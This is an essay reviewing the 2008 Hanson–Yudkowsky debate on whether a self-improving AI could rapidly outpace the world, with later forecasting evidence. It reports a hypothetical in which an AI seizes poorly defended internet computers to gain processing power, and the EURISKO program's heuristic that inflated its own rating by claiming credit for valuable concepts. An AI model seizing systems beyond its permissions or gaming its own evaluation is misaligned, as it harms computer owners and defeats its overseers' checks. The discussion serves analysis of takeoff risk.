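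The example is much less informative about speed. At a k of 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,160 rounds of splitting, so a doubling time of two minutes means each round lasted about a tenth of a second. If each round of AI improvement took a month, the same k would give a doubling time of 96 years. A foom therefore needs short rounds or a k well above 1, and the existence of a threshold does not show that an AI would have either. Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact because every neutron does the same thing, whereas an AI cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice and would have to keep finding new ones.

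Yudkowsky also said that economists mostly study repeatable production and treat new discoveries as something that scientists and engineers supply from outside. He asked readers to correct him if this was unfair. Hanson and another commenter pointed him to endogenous growth theory, which explains technical progress by causes inside the economy, such as spending on research. Kremer's population model is one example of the theory. Hanson particularly recommended Martin Weitzman's 1998 paper "Recombinant Growth", and Yudkowsky retracted his claim.

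In the comments on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Chris Hibbert objected that Fermi could use his theory to predict where k would pass 1, while growth models did not describe the mechanism of discovery well enough to do this for machines. Hanson granted that the models were nowhere near as precise as fission theory, but thought they were at least as well developed and as well constrained by evidence as Yudkowsky's ideas. Another reader, Tyrrell, thought the reactor story suited Hanson better than Yudkowsky, since Fermi was the one with an established theory and a definite prediction. Economists had studied the feedback from old discoveries to new ones, but the researchers in their models are normally people, whose minds stay the same while their knowledge grows. Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson could therefore use these models to calculate k for an AI that redesigns itself.

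Yudkowsky defined an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole class of problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did in physics. Natural selection rarely produces such insights. He imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add five to a number, and later the ability to add six to odd numbers, until these special cases cover nearly every problem they meet and evolving general addition no longer gives them an advantage. A person can understand addition once and apply it everywhere. The closest thing he found in biology was the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, which could make many more kinds of protein than it was making when it first evolved. He expected an AI's progress to jump when it became able to do AI theory, because it could then look for insights into its own design.

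Hanson replied that insights vary enormously in scope, probably following something like a power law, with many that help with a few problems and a few that help with many. Broad insights give a lasting advantage, while narrow ones are useful only as long as their problems remain relevant. If he is right, a machine that was good at finding insights would mostly find narrow ones, and its progress would be smoother than the example of calculus suggests. A large jump would require a broad insight into intelligence itself that AI researchers had not yet found.

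### Recursion, and a compiler that runs out of gains

Yudkowsky considered recursion the most important and most difficult of the five, and he began with a case where it fails. An optimizing compiler translates a program into machine code and makes it run faster. A compiler is also a program, so a programmer can run it on its own code, but this usually speeds it up only once. The new compiler does the same job faster but has no new optimizations, so compiling its code again produces the same machine code.

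Yudkowsky then considered a compiler with more optimizations to try than it has time for. Suppose the first pass makes it 20% faster. On the second pass it can try 20% more optimizations in the same time, which raises the total gain to 24%. The third pass raises the gain to 24.8%, and later passes bring it closer to 25% but never above it. Each extra gain is a fifth of the one before, so k is 0.2. By the same arithmetic, a compiler that doubled its speed on the first pass would keep improving forever, but only if it never ran out of useful optimizations. Yudkowsky said even his own example was unrealistic, because it assumed that twice as much searching finds twice as much improvement. He thought EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that could modify its own rules, had stopped improving for a similar reason, and that Engelbart's tools had not helped Engelbart's team enough with making the next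 set of tools.

Hanson asked why only changes to a mind should count as recursive. Many important innovations have let people change something they previously had to accept, and each has created more opportunities to improve everything else, yet growth rates have rarely jumped. He also questioned Yudkowsky's suggestion that a computer gave its user an advantage of about 10%, asking whether a modern office worker was really only 10% more productive than one in 1950. Yudkowsky answered that he was counting only gains that people could reinvest in making better tools, and that most office work produced none. The distinction is useful because an invention can make a society much richer while doing little to speed up the next one. But the 10% figure was a guess, and neither man tried to measure the advantage.

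The last source, which Yudkowsky called magic, is that a smarter mind may find ways to improve that nobody can imagine beforehand. He wrote that Victorians asked about the future would have talked about flying machines and gigantic engines, and perhaps a few would have thought of space travel, but hardly anyone would have thought of nanotechnology. Yet the people who later surprised them had the same kind of brain. Magic is a good reason to be uncertain about what a much smarter mind could do, but unlike the other four sources, it is not a mechanism that speeds up progress. A self-improving AI could also run into obstacles that nobody had imagined.

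### Folding the curve in on itself

Yudkowsky described recursion as folding the curve of optimization in on itself. Let y be the amount of progress so far. If the optimizer stays the same, progress depends only on how long it has been working, so y = f(t), where t is time. If progress also improves the optimizer, the rate of progress depends on the amount so far, and the equation becomes dy/dt = f(y). For example, suppose a bond pays $10 a year. An investor who spends each payment will have received $10 after one year, $20 after two, and $30 after three. If the investor uses each payment to buy more bonds, the total grows exponentially.

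The reinvestment has to continue for growth to compound. Somebody who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single bond paying $500 a year now earns $100,500, but their income doesn't keep growing. Yudkowsky thought computers helped chip designers in roughly this way. He guessed that the power of Intel's chips might double every nineteen months instead of every eighteen if its engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, and every seventeen if they had computers from ten years in the future.

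He then imagined that the engineers were brain emulations running on the chips they designed. Each doubling still takes them eighteen months of subjective time, but they run faster as the chips improve. The first doubling takes eighteen calendar months, the second nine and the third four and a half, so in theory an infinite number would fit into three years. Yudkowsky did not expect this to happen, because physical limits would eventually stop it. He also found the example uninteresting in one respect, since the engineers became faster but no smarter. He used it to show the difference between working with computers and running on them. Chips from six doublings ahead would barely help today's engineers but would make the emulated ones work 64 times as fast.

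Hanson thought this left the main question open. If "recursive" means that growth accelerates, one still has to show that a given AI would be recursive. If it means only that several factors help one another to grow, many economic processes are recursive and do not accelerate. He added that Yudkowsky's model left out the usual parts of even the simplest growth models. Outside a very simple model, he also could not see where Yudkowsky drew the line between Intel's weak feedback and the strong feedback needed for a foom.

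The effect of folding depends heavily on the original curve. Each folded curve in the table starts at y = 1. All the curves except the square root are Yudkowsky's examples.

| Progress with a fixed optimizer | Folded equation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| y = √t | dy/dt = √y | y = (1 + t/2)²; growth continues, but each doubling takes longer |
| y = t | dy/dt = y | y = e^t; doublings take equally long |
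| y = t² | dy/dt = y² | y = 1/(1 − t); infinite when t = 1 |
| y = e^t | dy/dt = e^y | infinite when t is about 0.37 |

Yudkowsky argued that a folded curve should almost always go flat or shoot upwards. A gentle takeoff would need "exactly the right law of diminishing returns", which he thought unlikely. He was right about steady exponential growth, which appears only in the second row and disappears if the returns are slightly better or worse. But the square-root curve also grows without limit and never explodes, and so does any other power of t between zero and one. An AI would therefore keep improving itself, at a gradually falling percentage rate, under a wide range of diminishing returns. Yudkowsky also told Hanson that with sublinear returns the folded version would be slower than the original. The square-root curve is a counterexample, since it grows faster after folding, though not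 explosively.

Yudkowsky predicted only the general shape of the curve and did not rely on these equations for a forecast. Real progress would include bottlenecks and lucky finds, and he expected recursion to magnify even small irregularities. One such irregularity was a sudden increase in hardware. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors, improving so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or finds a business that pays for renting more. He suggested that, for an AI somewhere between a simple search program and a human, ten thousand times as much computing power might make optimization only ten times as fast, so the planned changes would take five years. But each improvement would now run on far more hardware and so produce more improvements in turn, much as extra uranium gives each neutron a better chance of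 splitting an atom. The AI could therefore pass k = 1 without any new ideas.

### The first replicator and the chimpanzee

When an AI's improvements feed back into its ability to improve itself, its growth can be gentle or explosive, so Yudkowsky needed evidence about how hard it is to improve a mind. He found it in two earlier events that he thought had broken with everything before them.

The first was the origin of life. Before then, a star that burned for a long time did nothing to make the next star last longer, so nothing built on earlier success. If the first molecule able to copy itself had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of forming by accident and then made ten billion copies, the chance of coming across that pattern would rise to 10⁻²⁰. Yudkowsky thought the copying mistakes mattered much more than the number of copies. Some of the faulty copies were better at copying themselves, and their own faulty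 copies were sometimes better still, which began a search that eventually produced every living thing. He admitted that if he had been watching, he might have expected the molecule to spread to the walls of its tidal pool and stop.

Hanson agreed with everything important in this account, though he thought life had probably started before the Earth existed. The case shows that a new kind of process can make all earlier trends useless for forecasting, but not that self-improving AI would be such a process. It is also a poor guide to how fast such an AI would improve. By Hanson's list of fossil events, more than two billion years passed between the first cells and the first cells that reproduced sexually. The first replicator also had no rivals, whereas an AI project would start in a world full of other optimizers.

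The gap between humans and chimpanzees is closer to the case of AI because it concerns minds. Yudkowsky imagined two observers arguing about early humans who had not yet achieved anything. The more optimistic one predicts that a billion years from now, brains will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in only ten years. The sceptic replies that chimpanzees share 95% of their genes with humans and should therefore do 95% as well, and both turn out to be badly wrong. Yudkowsky suggested several possible reasons, including a cascade of improvements and a threshold in intelligence itself, where one last part makes the whole machine far more powerful. He considered this evidence only lightly suggestive, since a lot of evolution can happen in a few million years. Hanson instead stressed the barrier to copying between species.

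Yudkowsky concluded from the course of human evolution that the search for better brains had met no diminishing returns, at least up to the human level. Natural selection worked on human ancestors with roughly constant strength, yet getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as getting from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. The human brain also did not need a hundred times the computing power of a chimpanzee's, and it is about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who thought each step in improving an AI would be exponentially harder than the last had to explain why the steps had not become harder for natural selection, which has no insight.

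This is probably his best evidence, but it covers a single line of descent over a limited range of ability. He acknowledged that intelligent designers might take the easy improvements first and run into diminishing returns where blind evolution had not. The choice of case also matters, because natural selection acted on chimpanzees during the same few million years without producing a similar series of improvements in their brains. The human line shows a steep path upwards from one starting point, but it is weak evidence of how often a mind that redesigns itself would find one.

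## Can past cases guide forecasts of something new?

Hanson and Yudkowsky both drew large conclusions from a handful of past events, and nobody had yet seen a machine redesign its own mind. They therefore spent a good part of the debate on method, arguing about how much anyone could learn about such a machine from the history of brains, farming and industry, and what to rely on where that history didn't help.

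### Three kinds of problem

Yudkowsky set out his position on 18 November 2008 in "The Weak Inside View". At a meeting in Oxford, Hanson had proposed checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth curves. The proposal surprised Yudkowsky, who had never thought his view of optimization ought to produce numbers. He explained his reluctance by dividing forecasting problems into three kinds.

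When every part of a problem is precisely predictable, a forecaster can calculate a result that nobody has seen before. Engineers, for example, could plot the course of the first Moon rocket before its launch. Other problems, such as building projects, have many past cases with similar causes. Planners of these projects are usually too optimistic, and unforeseen troubles are common. For such problems Yudkowsky recommended the outside view, in which planners look up how similar projects turned out and expect much the same, without adjusting for the reasons this one seems special. Neither method works for a new kind of event, in which the underlying causes change. He thought forecasters could then use only what he called the weak inside view, which means picturing the causes and drawing loose conclusions, and only where the arguments strongly favor one side.

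Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 2008 he would not have bet against somebody who extended the trend to 2015. But all the data come from chips designed by human engineers, whose neurons run at the same speed. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had extended his graphs well past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. By then machines might be doing the engineering, so Kurzweil was extending the trend past a possible change in its cause. Yudkowsky argued that if minds a million times faster than people took over the work, progress ought to speed up. He did not say by how much, and he allowed that computing power might rise rapidly to the limits of physics and stop. But he would be "downright indignant" if the faster engineers made slower progress than human ones.

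This argument is convincing because its conclusion is limited to the direction of a change. But a local takeoff depends on the size of the change, since a single project has to improve much faster than its rivals can copy it or catch up. Yudkowsky himself said that his method could not provide such quantities.

Hanson also could not get his whole forecast from the record of past growth. He gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series of growth modes would stop, so a failure would give him only "one or two bits of surprise", about as much as getting heads on one coin flip or on two in a row. Yet he put the chance of a sudden takeover by one AI below 1%. If such a takeover would count as a failure of the series, he must have thought that at most one failure in 25 would take that form. He had to base that judgement on his arguments about trade, copying and the piecemeal nature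 of innovation.

### Tested and untested abstractions

Hanson replied the next day in "Abstraction, Not Analogy" that every forecast relies on abstractions, which keep some features of a thing and ignore the rest. He gave the example of a hammer. One needs its length and the mass of its head to work out how hard it hits, its length and conductivity to see that nobody should hold it up in a thunderstorm, and its texture and colour to judge it as a wall decoration. A mask of similar texture and colour is like the hammer only for the last purpose. Hanson thought that no feature is deep or superficial in itself, so the real dispute was whether economists' abstractions about growth or Yudkowsky's about optimization suited the subject better.

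Yudkowsky asked where the abstractions came from. Hanson had said that the burden of carrying a hammer in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass. But a thin pin ten feet long has little of either and would still be a great nuisance. People see that shape matters too because they imagine fitting the pin into the box, and they use this causal picture to decide which features count. Similarly, anyone who puts farming, industry and self-improving AI into one class has already judged that similar causes drive them. Yudkowsky called this "very much an Inside View", even if the forecaster then uses the class to take an outside view.

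He also thought causal reasoning could predict a new result, as long as the parts that produce it are familiar. We can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people. Someone who knew enough biochemistry could predict it without any earlier deaths, from the way a chemical in the plant disrupts the junctions between nerves and muscles.

Hanson answered that thousands of economists had used his abstractions for decades, unlike Yudkowsky's. He generalized this point in "Test Near, Apply Far" on 3 December, arguing that because it is "way too easy" to invent theories, people should test them first where they know a lot. When companies asked him, as they often did, whether prediction markets, in which traders bet on future events, could forecast the distant future, he said yes. But he told them to test the markets on topics where they could make many similar forecasts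 in a short time and compare the results with those of other methods. Similarly, he argued that a physicist who explains the great voids in the universe by a new kind of matter should look for some of it nearby.

Yudkowsky tried Hanson's rule on the arrival of human intelligence, asking which ideas tested before humans existed would have predicted what humans would do. Hanson conceded that some possible observers might not have had enough evidence to predict this well. His rule can therefore fail on the sort of event they were arguing about. But new theories would have been no more reliable, because the same observers would have had no way to tell the right one from the many wrong ones.

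### What a good fit proves

On 4 December, in "Underconstrained Abstractions", Yudkowsky argued that testing a theory against history proves less than it seems to, because several theories usually fit. His example was the recombinant growth models Hanson had recommended, in which people make new ideas by combining old ones. If researchers combine ideas three at a time, a hundred ideas offer 161,700 combinations. There are soon far more combinations than anyone can explore, so growth depends on the number of people exploring them. Yudkowsky said that only this conclusion is tested against the data. Any theory in which there are more ideas than people to exploit them would fit equally well, so the fit is not evidence that ideas arise by combination.

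Moore's law has the same weakness. Chip power might rise with time alone, with investment, or with the amount of thinking human researchers do. Investment had grown even faster than chip power, so if investment was the driver, the law conceals diminishing returns. All three readings fit the record up to 2008, but they lead to very different forecasts for a world in which computers do the research. The record can't show which is right because the researchers' speed of thought never varied.

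A forecaster can also get the trend right but apply it wrongly. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power and used the growth of computing to predict when AI would arrive. By Yudkowsky's account, this gave a date of around 2008. Supercomputers in 2008 were more powerful than Moravec had expected, but AI had not arrived.

Hanson complained that "verify" was too high a standard, and asked only that other researchers should have vetted an idea against rival ideas and data. Yudkowsky then asked whether chips would have improved at the same pace if the computers of 1970 could already have run a researcher as able and as fast as a human, and which vetted abstraction gives the answer. Hanson pointed to his own growth model of machine labour. Yudkowsky objected that machine workers in the model became cheaper over time but never faster than people. "How many new assumptions,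 exactly, are fatal?" he asked. Hanson explained that simple economic models combine the number of workers and how fast each one thinks into one total for labour. Yudkowsky replied that nine women cannot have a baby in one month, and that a hundred times as many programmers do not achieve what the original group would in a hundred times as many years. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers separately from their number.

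Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in this exchange. Economists had tested their ideas about labour on human workers, and Hanson had to add an untested assumption to apply them to machines.

Hanson argued more successfully against Yudkowsky's use of possible models. Yudkowsky had argued that people could comfortably follow an AI's progress only within a narrow range of speeds, so an AI would almost certainly be either too slow to matter or too fast to follow. In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", Hanson imagined a company that forecasts its sales this way. It tries many models of demand, and in nearly all of them sales grow either so slowly that investors lose most of a million dollars or so fast that they soon make billions. The company concludes that it is a great investment even if the fast models have only a 0.1% chance of being true. Hanson objected that very few million-dollar investments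 have ever earned billions, however many of the possible models are fast. Yudkowsky replied that Microsoft and Google exist, so no universal law forbids such growth, but he agreed that the vast majority of AIs would not take off. Hanson said he had never denied that things sometimes explode. He denied only that finding models in which they do is strong evidence that they will.

Both men drew on past cases, and both had to judge which ones resembled AI. Hanson used the record of business ventures as a reference class, which required a judgment that an AI project belongs in it. Yudkowsky doubted such classes, but he compared self-improving AI with the origin of life and of human minds. He said he meant this only as a guide to how large the event would be, but Hanson asked in "What Core Argument?" why anyone should accept the comparison even for that purpose.

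### How they could have checked

To test Hanson's growth modes properly, one would have to predict one of the jumps using only data from before it. His check on data up to 1900 did not do this, because industry had already arrived by then. There are also few cases to try, since there have been only three or four jumps. His conclusion that leads stay small would have been easier to test. He could have looked at many fields in which a product helps to make its successor, such as programming tools, and measured how far ahead the leader usually gets and for how long. He discussed one such case, Engelbart's team, at length.

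In a post of 3 December, Yudkowsky listed outcomes that his analysis ruled out. One was an AI that improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops. Another was an AI that hardly modifies itself, which programmers smoothly improve to human level and beyond without its ever gaining insight into its own workings or setting off an intelligence explosion. He added that programmers could smoothly bring an AI to merely average human ability, but that this would count against him "to some degree". These outcomes would test his analysis, but nobody could check for them until AI came close to human ability.

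Yudkowsky could have made a prediction about a nearer case. Programs that tune their own code already existed, and he could have predicted how much each further round of tuning would gain, then let other people measure it. He already knew the outcomes of his main examples, EURISKO and the optimizing compiler. Hanson also suggested that Yudkowsky's claim about natural selection and brain size would be publishable with more analysis. Yudkowsky replied that he did not know whether anyone had studied the question, and that rough figures were enough for his point.

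### Bias and honest disagreement

Hanson gave another reason to distrust dramatic forecasts in "Abstract/Distant Future Bias" on 26 November. He drew on an article in *Science* by the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope, who found that people think more abstractly, and in some ways more confidently, about things that are far away in time or space, or socially distant. Students, for example, were more confident that an experiment would confirm a theory when they expected it to take place further in the future. Hanson concluded that people are primed to imagine history leading to a global conflict with a united alien enemy, and that they neglect a future of trillions of quirky creatures who mostly get along.

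Yudkowsky objected that this reverses a mistake instead of correcting it. If people are biased towards believing nine things about the future, it does not follow that all nine are false. At most, it follows that people neglect futures in which at least one of them is false. Hanson granted that a bias towards an idea does not make the idea wrong, but he replied that the bias seems to make people keep adding elements that match those already in the story. His own list of symptoms included relying too much on trends, however, so the warning applies as much to extending growth curves as to imagining a foom.

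They also argued about whether two honest people could go on disagreeing at all, given Aumann's theorem. Yudkowsky worked through an example in "The Mechanics of Disagreement". One person thinks it 80% likely that a coin came up heads, which is odds of 4 to 1. Another hears this and answers 25%, or 1 to 3. If the second has fully counted the first person's evidence, they must have separate evidence of 12 to 1 for tails, and the first should accept their answer. But perhaps the second person thinks the first is overconfident and counts that evidence as only 2 to 1. Then their own evidence is only 6 to 1 for tails. If the first person still thinks 4 to 1 was fair, they should settle on 40%. (Yudkowsky wrote 57%, which does not follow from his odds.)

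By this point the two were arguing about how far each could trust the other's judgement, and Yudkowsky thought such arguments trail off "into psychoanalysis and noise". He accepted three reasons for continuing to disagree with someone: their arguments are clearly flawed, they have clearly not taken in one's own, or they clearly trust themselves too much. He also warned that creationists use all three against scientists. Hanson added that an opponent who knew that someone disagreed only for such reasons would take the continued disagreement as a sign of their own error and give way. Anyone who keeps disagreeing must therefore also assume that the opponent does not believe they disagree only for such reasons.

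Hanson and Yudkowsky's own disagreement fits the second ground best. Yudkowsky admitted on 3 December that he might be criticising a distorted version of Hanson's scenario, and said that Hanson had distorted his. Aumann's theorem assumes that each side knows what the other believes, so their failure to agree is poor evidence that either was dishonest.

### How forecasts of AI have turned out

Later writers on AI kept the terms "outside view" and "inside view" but used them loosely. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo noted that the outside view had originally meant counting how often something happened in a class of similar cases. He said people had begun to use the term for extending trends, deferring to experts, correcting for bias by guesswork, and distrusting ideas that sound strange. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class,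 and complained that the other methods benefited from the good reputation of reference classes. He recommended dropping both terms and naming the specific method used. After Yudkowsky commented, Kokotajlo added that a reference class needs a larger sample and closer similarity than an analogy does.

By that standard, Hanson's growth modes are a mixture of trend and analogy. A later reviewer of the post similarly said that the label "outside view" overstated the strength of Hanson's reasoning. The reviewer kept using the terms, though, because looking for patterns and reasoning about mechanisms seem to be different activities.

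Some of these methods can now be compared with results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored 38 questions from a 2022 contest among 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier contests). Both groups underestimated AI progress. On three tests of language models and the date when AI would reach gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. The Olympiad result, on which Yudkowsky had also made a forecast, came in July 2025. Experts had given it a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%.

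The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, including those on subjects such as climate technology and weapons. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's but did not beat the trend rule. These results somewhat support trusting trends over personal judgement. But the Institute points out that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, while AI progress has been fast and uneven.

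Forecasters who expected fast progress predicted the results of many AI tests well a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
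| SWE-Bench Verified, repairing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer-security contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The revenue forecast was the worst miss. The survey had given an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI calculated that even tripling the correct figure would have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion. On Cybench, some forecasters seem to have gone wrong by reasoning about how hard the test was instead of extending the trend in scores.

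A detailed causal story has also had a partial test. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI that automates coding might lead to superintelligence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, reports that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months, but the group estimated that the top American companies were two months apart or less. The scenario also relied heavily on trends, so its record is not a clean test of causal reasoning, but it fits Yudkowsky's view that such reasoning is better for predicting what will happen than how fast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group's forecasts moved later during 2025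 and then slightly earlier again.

Expert surveys have produced unstable forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys held a year apart. The second survey's median for a similar-sounding milestone, the full automation of labour, was 2116, 69 years later. Experts also differ widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

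None of this evidence settles whose method to trust for a takeoff. Sarma and colleagues note that too few long-range forecasts have reached their target dates to show which forecasters are reliable. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk. In Epoch's survey, people who expected human-level machines before 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. These forecasts also cover years when people still did most AI research. Even Yudkowsky would have trusted a trend line over such a period, as he did for Moore's law up to 2015.

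## Does intelligence depend more on design or on accumulated knowledge?

The chance of a local takeoff depends on what makes a mind powerful. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in terms of architecture and content. Architecture is the general design of a mind, such as how it learns and searches for solutions. Content is the particular facts, skills and strategies it contains. If architecture matters most, one project might leave everybody else behind, because a small team could in principle discover a few design principles and keep them secret. But a small team could hardly gather on its own what millions of people have learned over centuries, so a project that worked alone would probably fall behind the others if content matters most.

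The boundary between design and knowledge is blurred. Hanson used "content" to mean both direct facts, such as the capital of France, and anything within an architecture that helps a mind focus its attention well, such as a baby's inborn sense of which patterns to expect. If a mind owed its power to a million little pieces, he would call them content even if Yudkowsky called them architecture. For a local takeoff, the number and size of the pieces matter more than what they are called.

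Hanson saw Engelbart's team as an example of the importance of small insights. By 1968 the team had shown the public a computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that traveling to the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He thought useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

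### EURISKO

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a self-improving program was EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford. It grew out of an earlier program, AM (Automated Mathematician). Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, describes how Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for combining and changing them. AM reached whole numbers and then arithmetic. One heuristic was to look for extreme examples, and AM found prime numbers by looking for numbers with very few divisors. But after about 200 discoveries it started producing nonsense, such as numbers that are both odd and even, and the share of useful new concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalls that AM had made super-intelligent machines seem close, but no generation of automated mathematicians followed.

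Lenat thought AM had stopped making useful discoveries because its heuristics suited sets but not the new fields it had reached, so he designed EURISKO to apply its heuristics to the heuristics themselves. For years the results were terrible. Lenat (1983) explains why in *EURISKO*. AM made small changes to short pieces of code in LISP, a programming language so close to mathematics that changing one useful concept slightly often produced another. But many heuristics had parts more than a page long, and the same kind of change nearly always ruined them. Lenat solved this by dividing each heuristic into many small labelled slots. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and simple changes began to produce useful heuristics.

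EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game whose players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of one trillion credits. Lenat had never played it. He described 146 concepts from the game to the program, had it simulate some 10,000 battles, and weeded out mistakes. Most human players entered about twenty lightly armoured ships with enormous guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It easily won the national championship in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, but EURISKO won again in 1982, and they asked Lenat to stop competing. Johnson reports that Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and the program 40%.

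The program was much worse at changing its own basic workings. Whenever it modified the code that controlled it, it introduced a bug. One new heuristic earned a very high rating just by entering its own name as the creator of other valuable concepts. Another was a rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be removed. Luckily, Lenat writes, that heuristic was one of the first EURISKO removed.

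Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed that EURISKO eventually stalled, but disagreed about why. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight and made changes either blindly or by simple rules, so too few of its improvements led to further ones. Lenat, who built the program, came to believe that it had too little knowledge, because the more a mind knows, the faster it can learn. Hanson found this plausible and complained that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's theory.

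Lenat had not always put knowledge first. In 1983 he concluded that finding a suitable way to represent knowledge was even more necessary than discovering new heuristics, and choosing a representation is largely a matter of design. Ten years later, he and his colleague R. V. Guha drew a different lesson from the same experience. They wrote that a project could get only so far by adjusting architecture, implementation and representation, and that content was the bottleneck. The nearest thing to a test of whether AM mainly lacked knowledge came when Lenat added some heuristics to it by hand. The share of useful discoveries rose only slightly, which is weak evidence against that theory, since he may have added too few heuristics or the wrong ones.

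### Cyc

Lenat's next project, Cyc, followed from his later view. He and his team set out to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand until it had enough to ask questions, read, and learn for itself. In "I Heart Cyc", on 1 December 2008, Hanson praised the "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" of what they had collected. He expected other serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought. He also noted that Cyc still had only a small fraction of common sense, so he saw little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

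Yudkowsky replied that almost everything in Cyc was "fake knowledge". He proposed replacing all the English names in a program with meaningless strings and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would still play chess just as well, but Cyc would be left with a little simple mathematics. He wrote that someone can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" without the chimpanzee learning anything about Paris. Hanson objected that replacing every word a person spoke or heard would also destroy their ability to converse. It would, but the person could still cook dinner, so the test does show a real difference. Hanson also argued that nobody knew which weak ability would best lead to stronger ones, and that it might be answering encyclopedia questions.

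When they met in 2011, Yudkowsky said that Cyc did not seem to work even as well as EURISKO, and he counted this against Lenat's theory. Hanson answered that it had never been clear how much knowledge would be enough. But unless the theory states an amount, no failure can refute it. Yudkowsky's explanation of EURISKO has the same weakness, because one can always claim that a stalled program needed another insight.

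Hanson's expectation about imports proved wrong, since the language models of the 2020s learned from ordinary text, mostly from the web, rather than from Cyc's hand-written statements. This counts against Cyc's format and method more than against the idea that a capable mind has to know a great deal.

### Cities, cars and babies

Hanson argued most vividly for the importance of accumulated knowledge in "Is the City-ularity Near?" Hanson and Yudkowsky print it among the posts of December 2008, but it is dated 9 February 2010. He noted that the land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how people had organised themselves there, and that nobody understands in depth why the city works so well. He then imagined geniuses who discover a mathematical theory of cities, build a far better one, attract everyone to it, and use the profits to conquer the world. Hanson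 wrote that nobody worries about this because cities work well mostly through "getting lots of details right". He thought minds also have many parts that depend on one another in intricate ways, so nobody would ever know enough to redesign a whole mind at once.

In 2011 Hanson added that a perfectly planned new city in the desert would attract few people. Yudkowsky replied that intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a particular design and function, than "like a city that's all over the place". He also compared the brain to a body with one large heart instead of a hundred little ones.

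The city comparison explains why redesigning a complex system is risky, but it exaggerates how hard content is to move. New York is valuable to each resident because the others live there, so a rival city would have to persuade them all to leave. Knowledge, by contrast, can be copied without removing the original. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2011 that an AI able to understand what people had put on the internet could download and absorb it very quickly. Such an AI would still need a great deal of content, but it wouldn't have to create it.

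They had discussed a similar case in 2008, when Yudkowsky asked whether a baby growing up was a case of raw data being fed into the right architecture. Hanson agreed that babies have good architecture and receive raw data, but said that they also inherit a sense of what to look for, and that adults direct their attention and tell them a great deal. He thought building in good rules of reasoning would not get an AI very far, and that its makers would have to find a way to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

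Hanson also warned against relying on insights that nobody had found yet. In the comments on "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", a post of 7 December 2008, he wrote that some systems are just a mass of details, and that anyone hoping for powerful insights should ask how often they occur and how many are needed. Yudkowsky replied that the first question is whether compact insights into intelligence exist, and the second is whether a group of a given size could find them in a reasonable time. Even if Yudkowsky was right that such insights exist, he could still be wrong about a local takeoff if they came slowly or to many groups at once.

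### How large are the missing insights?

The June 2011 debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital lasted about ninety minutes. The audience voted on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Hanson opposed the motion.

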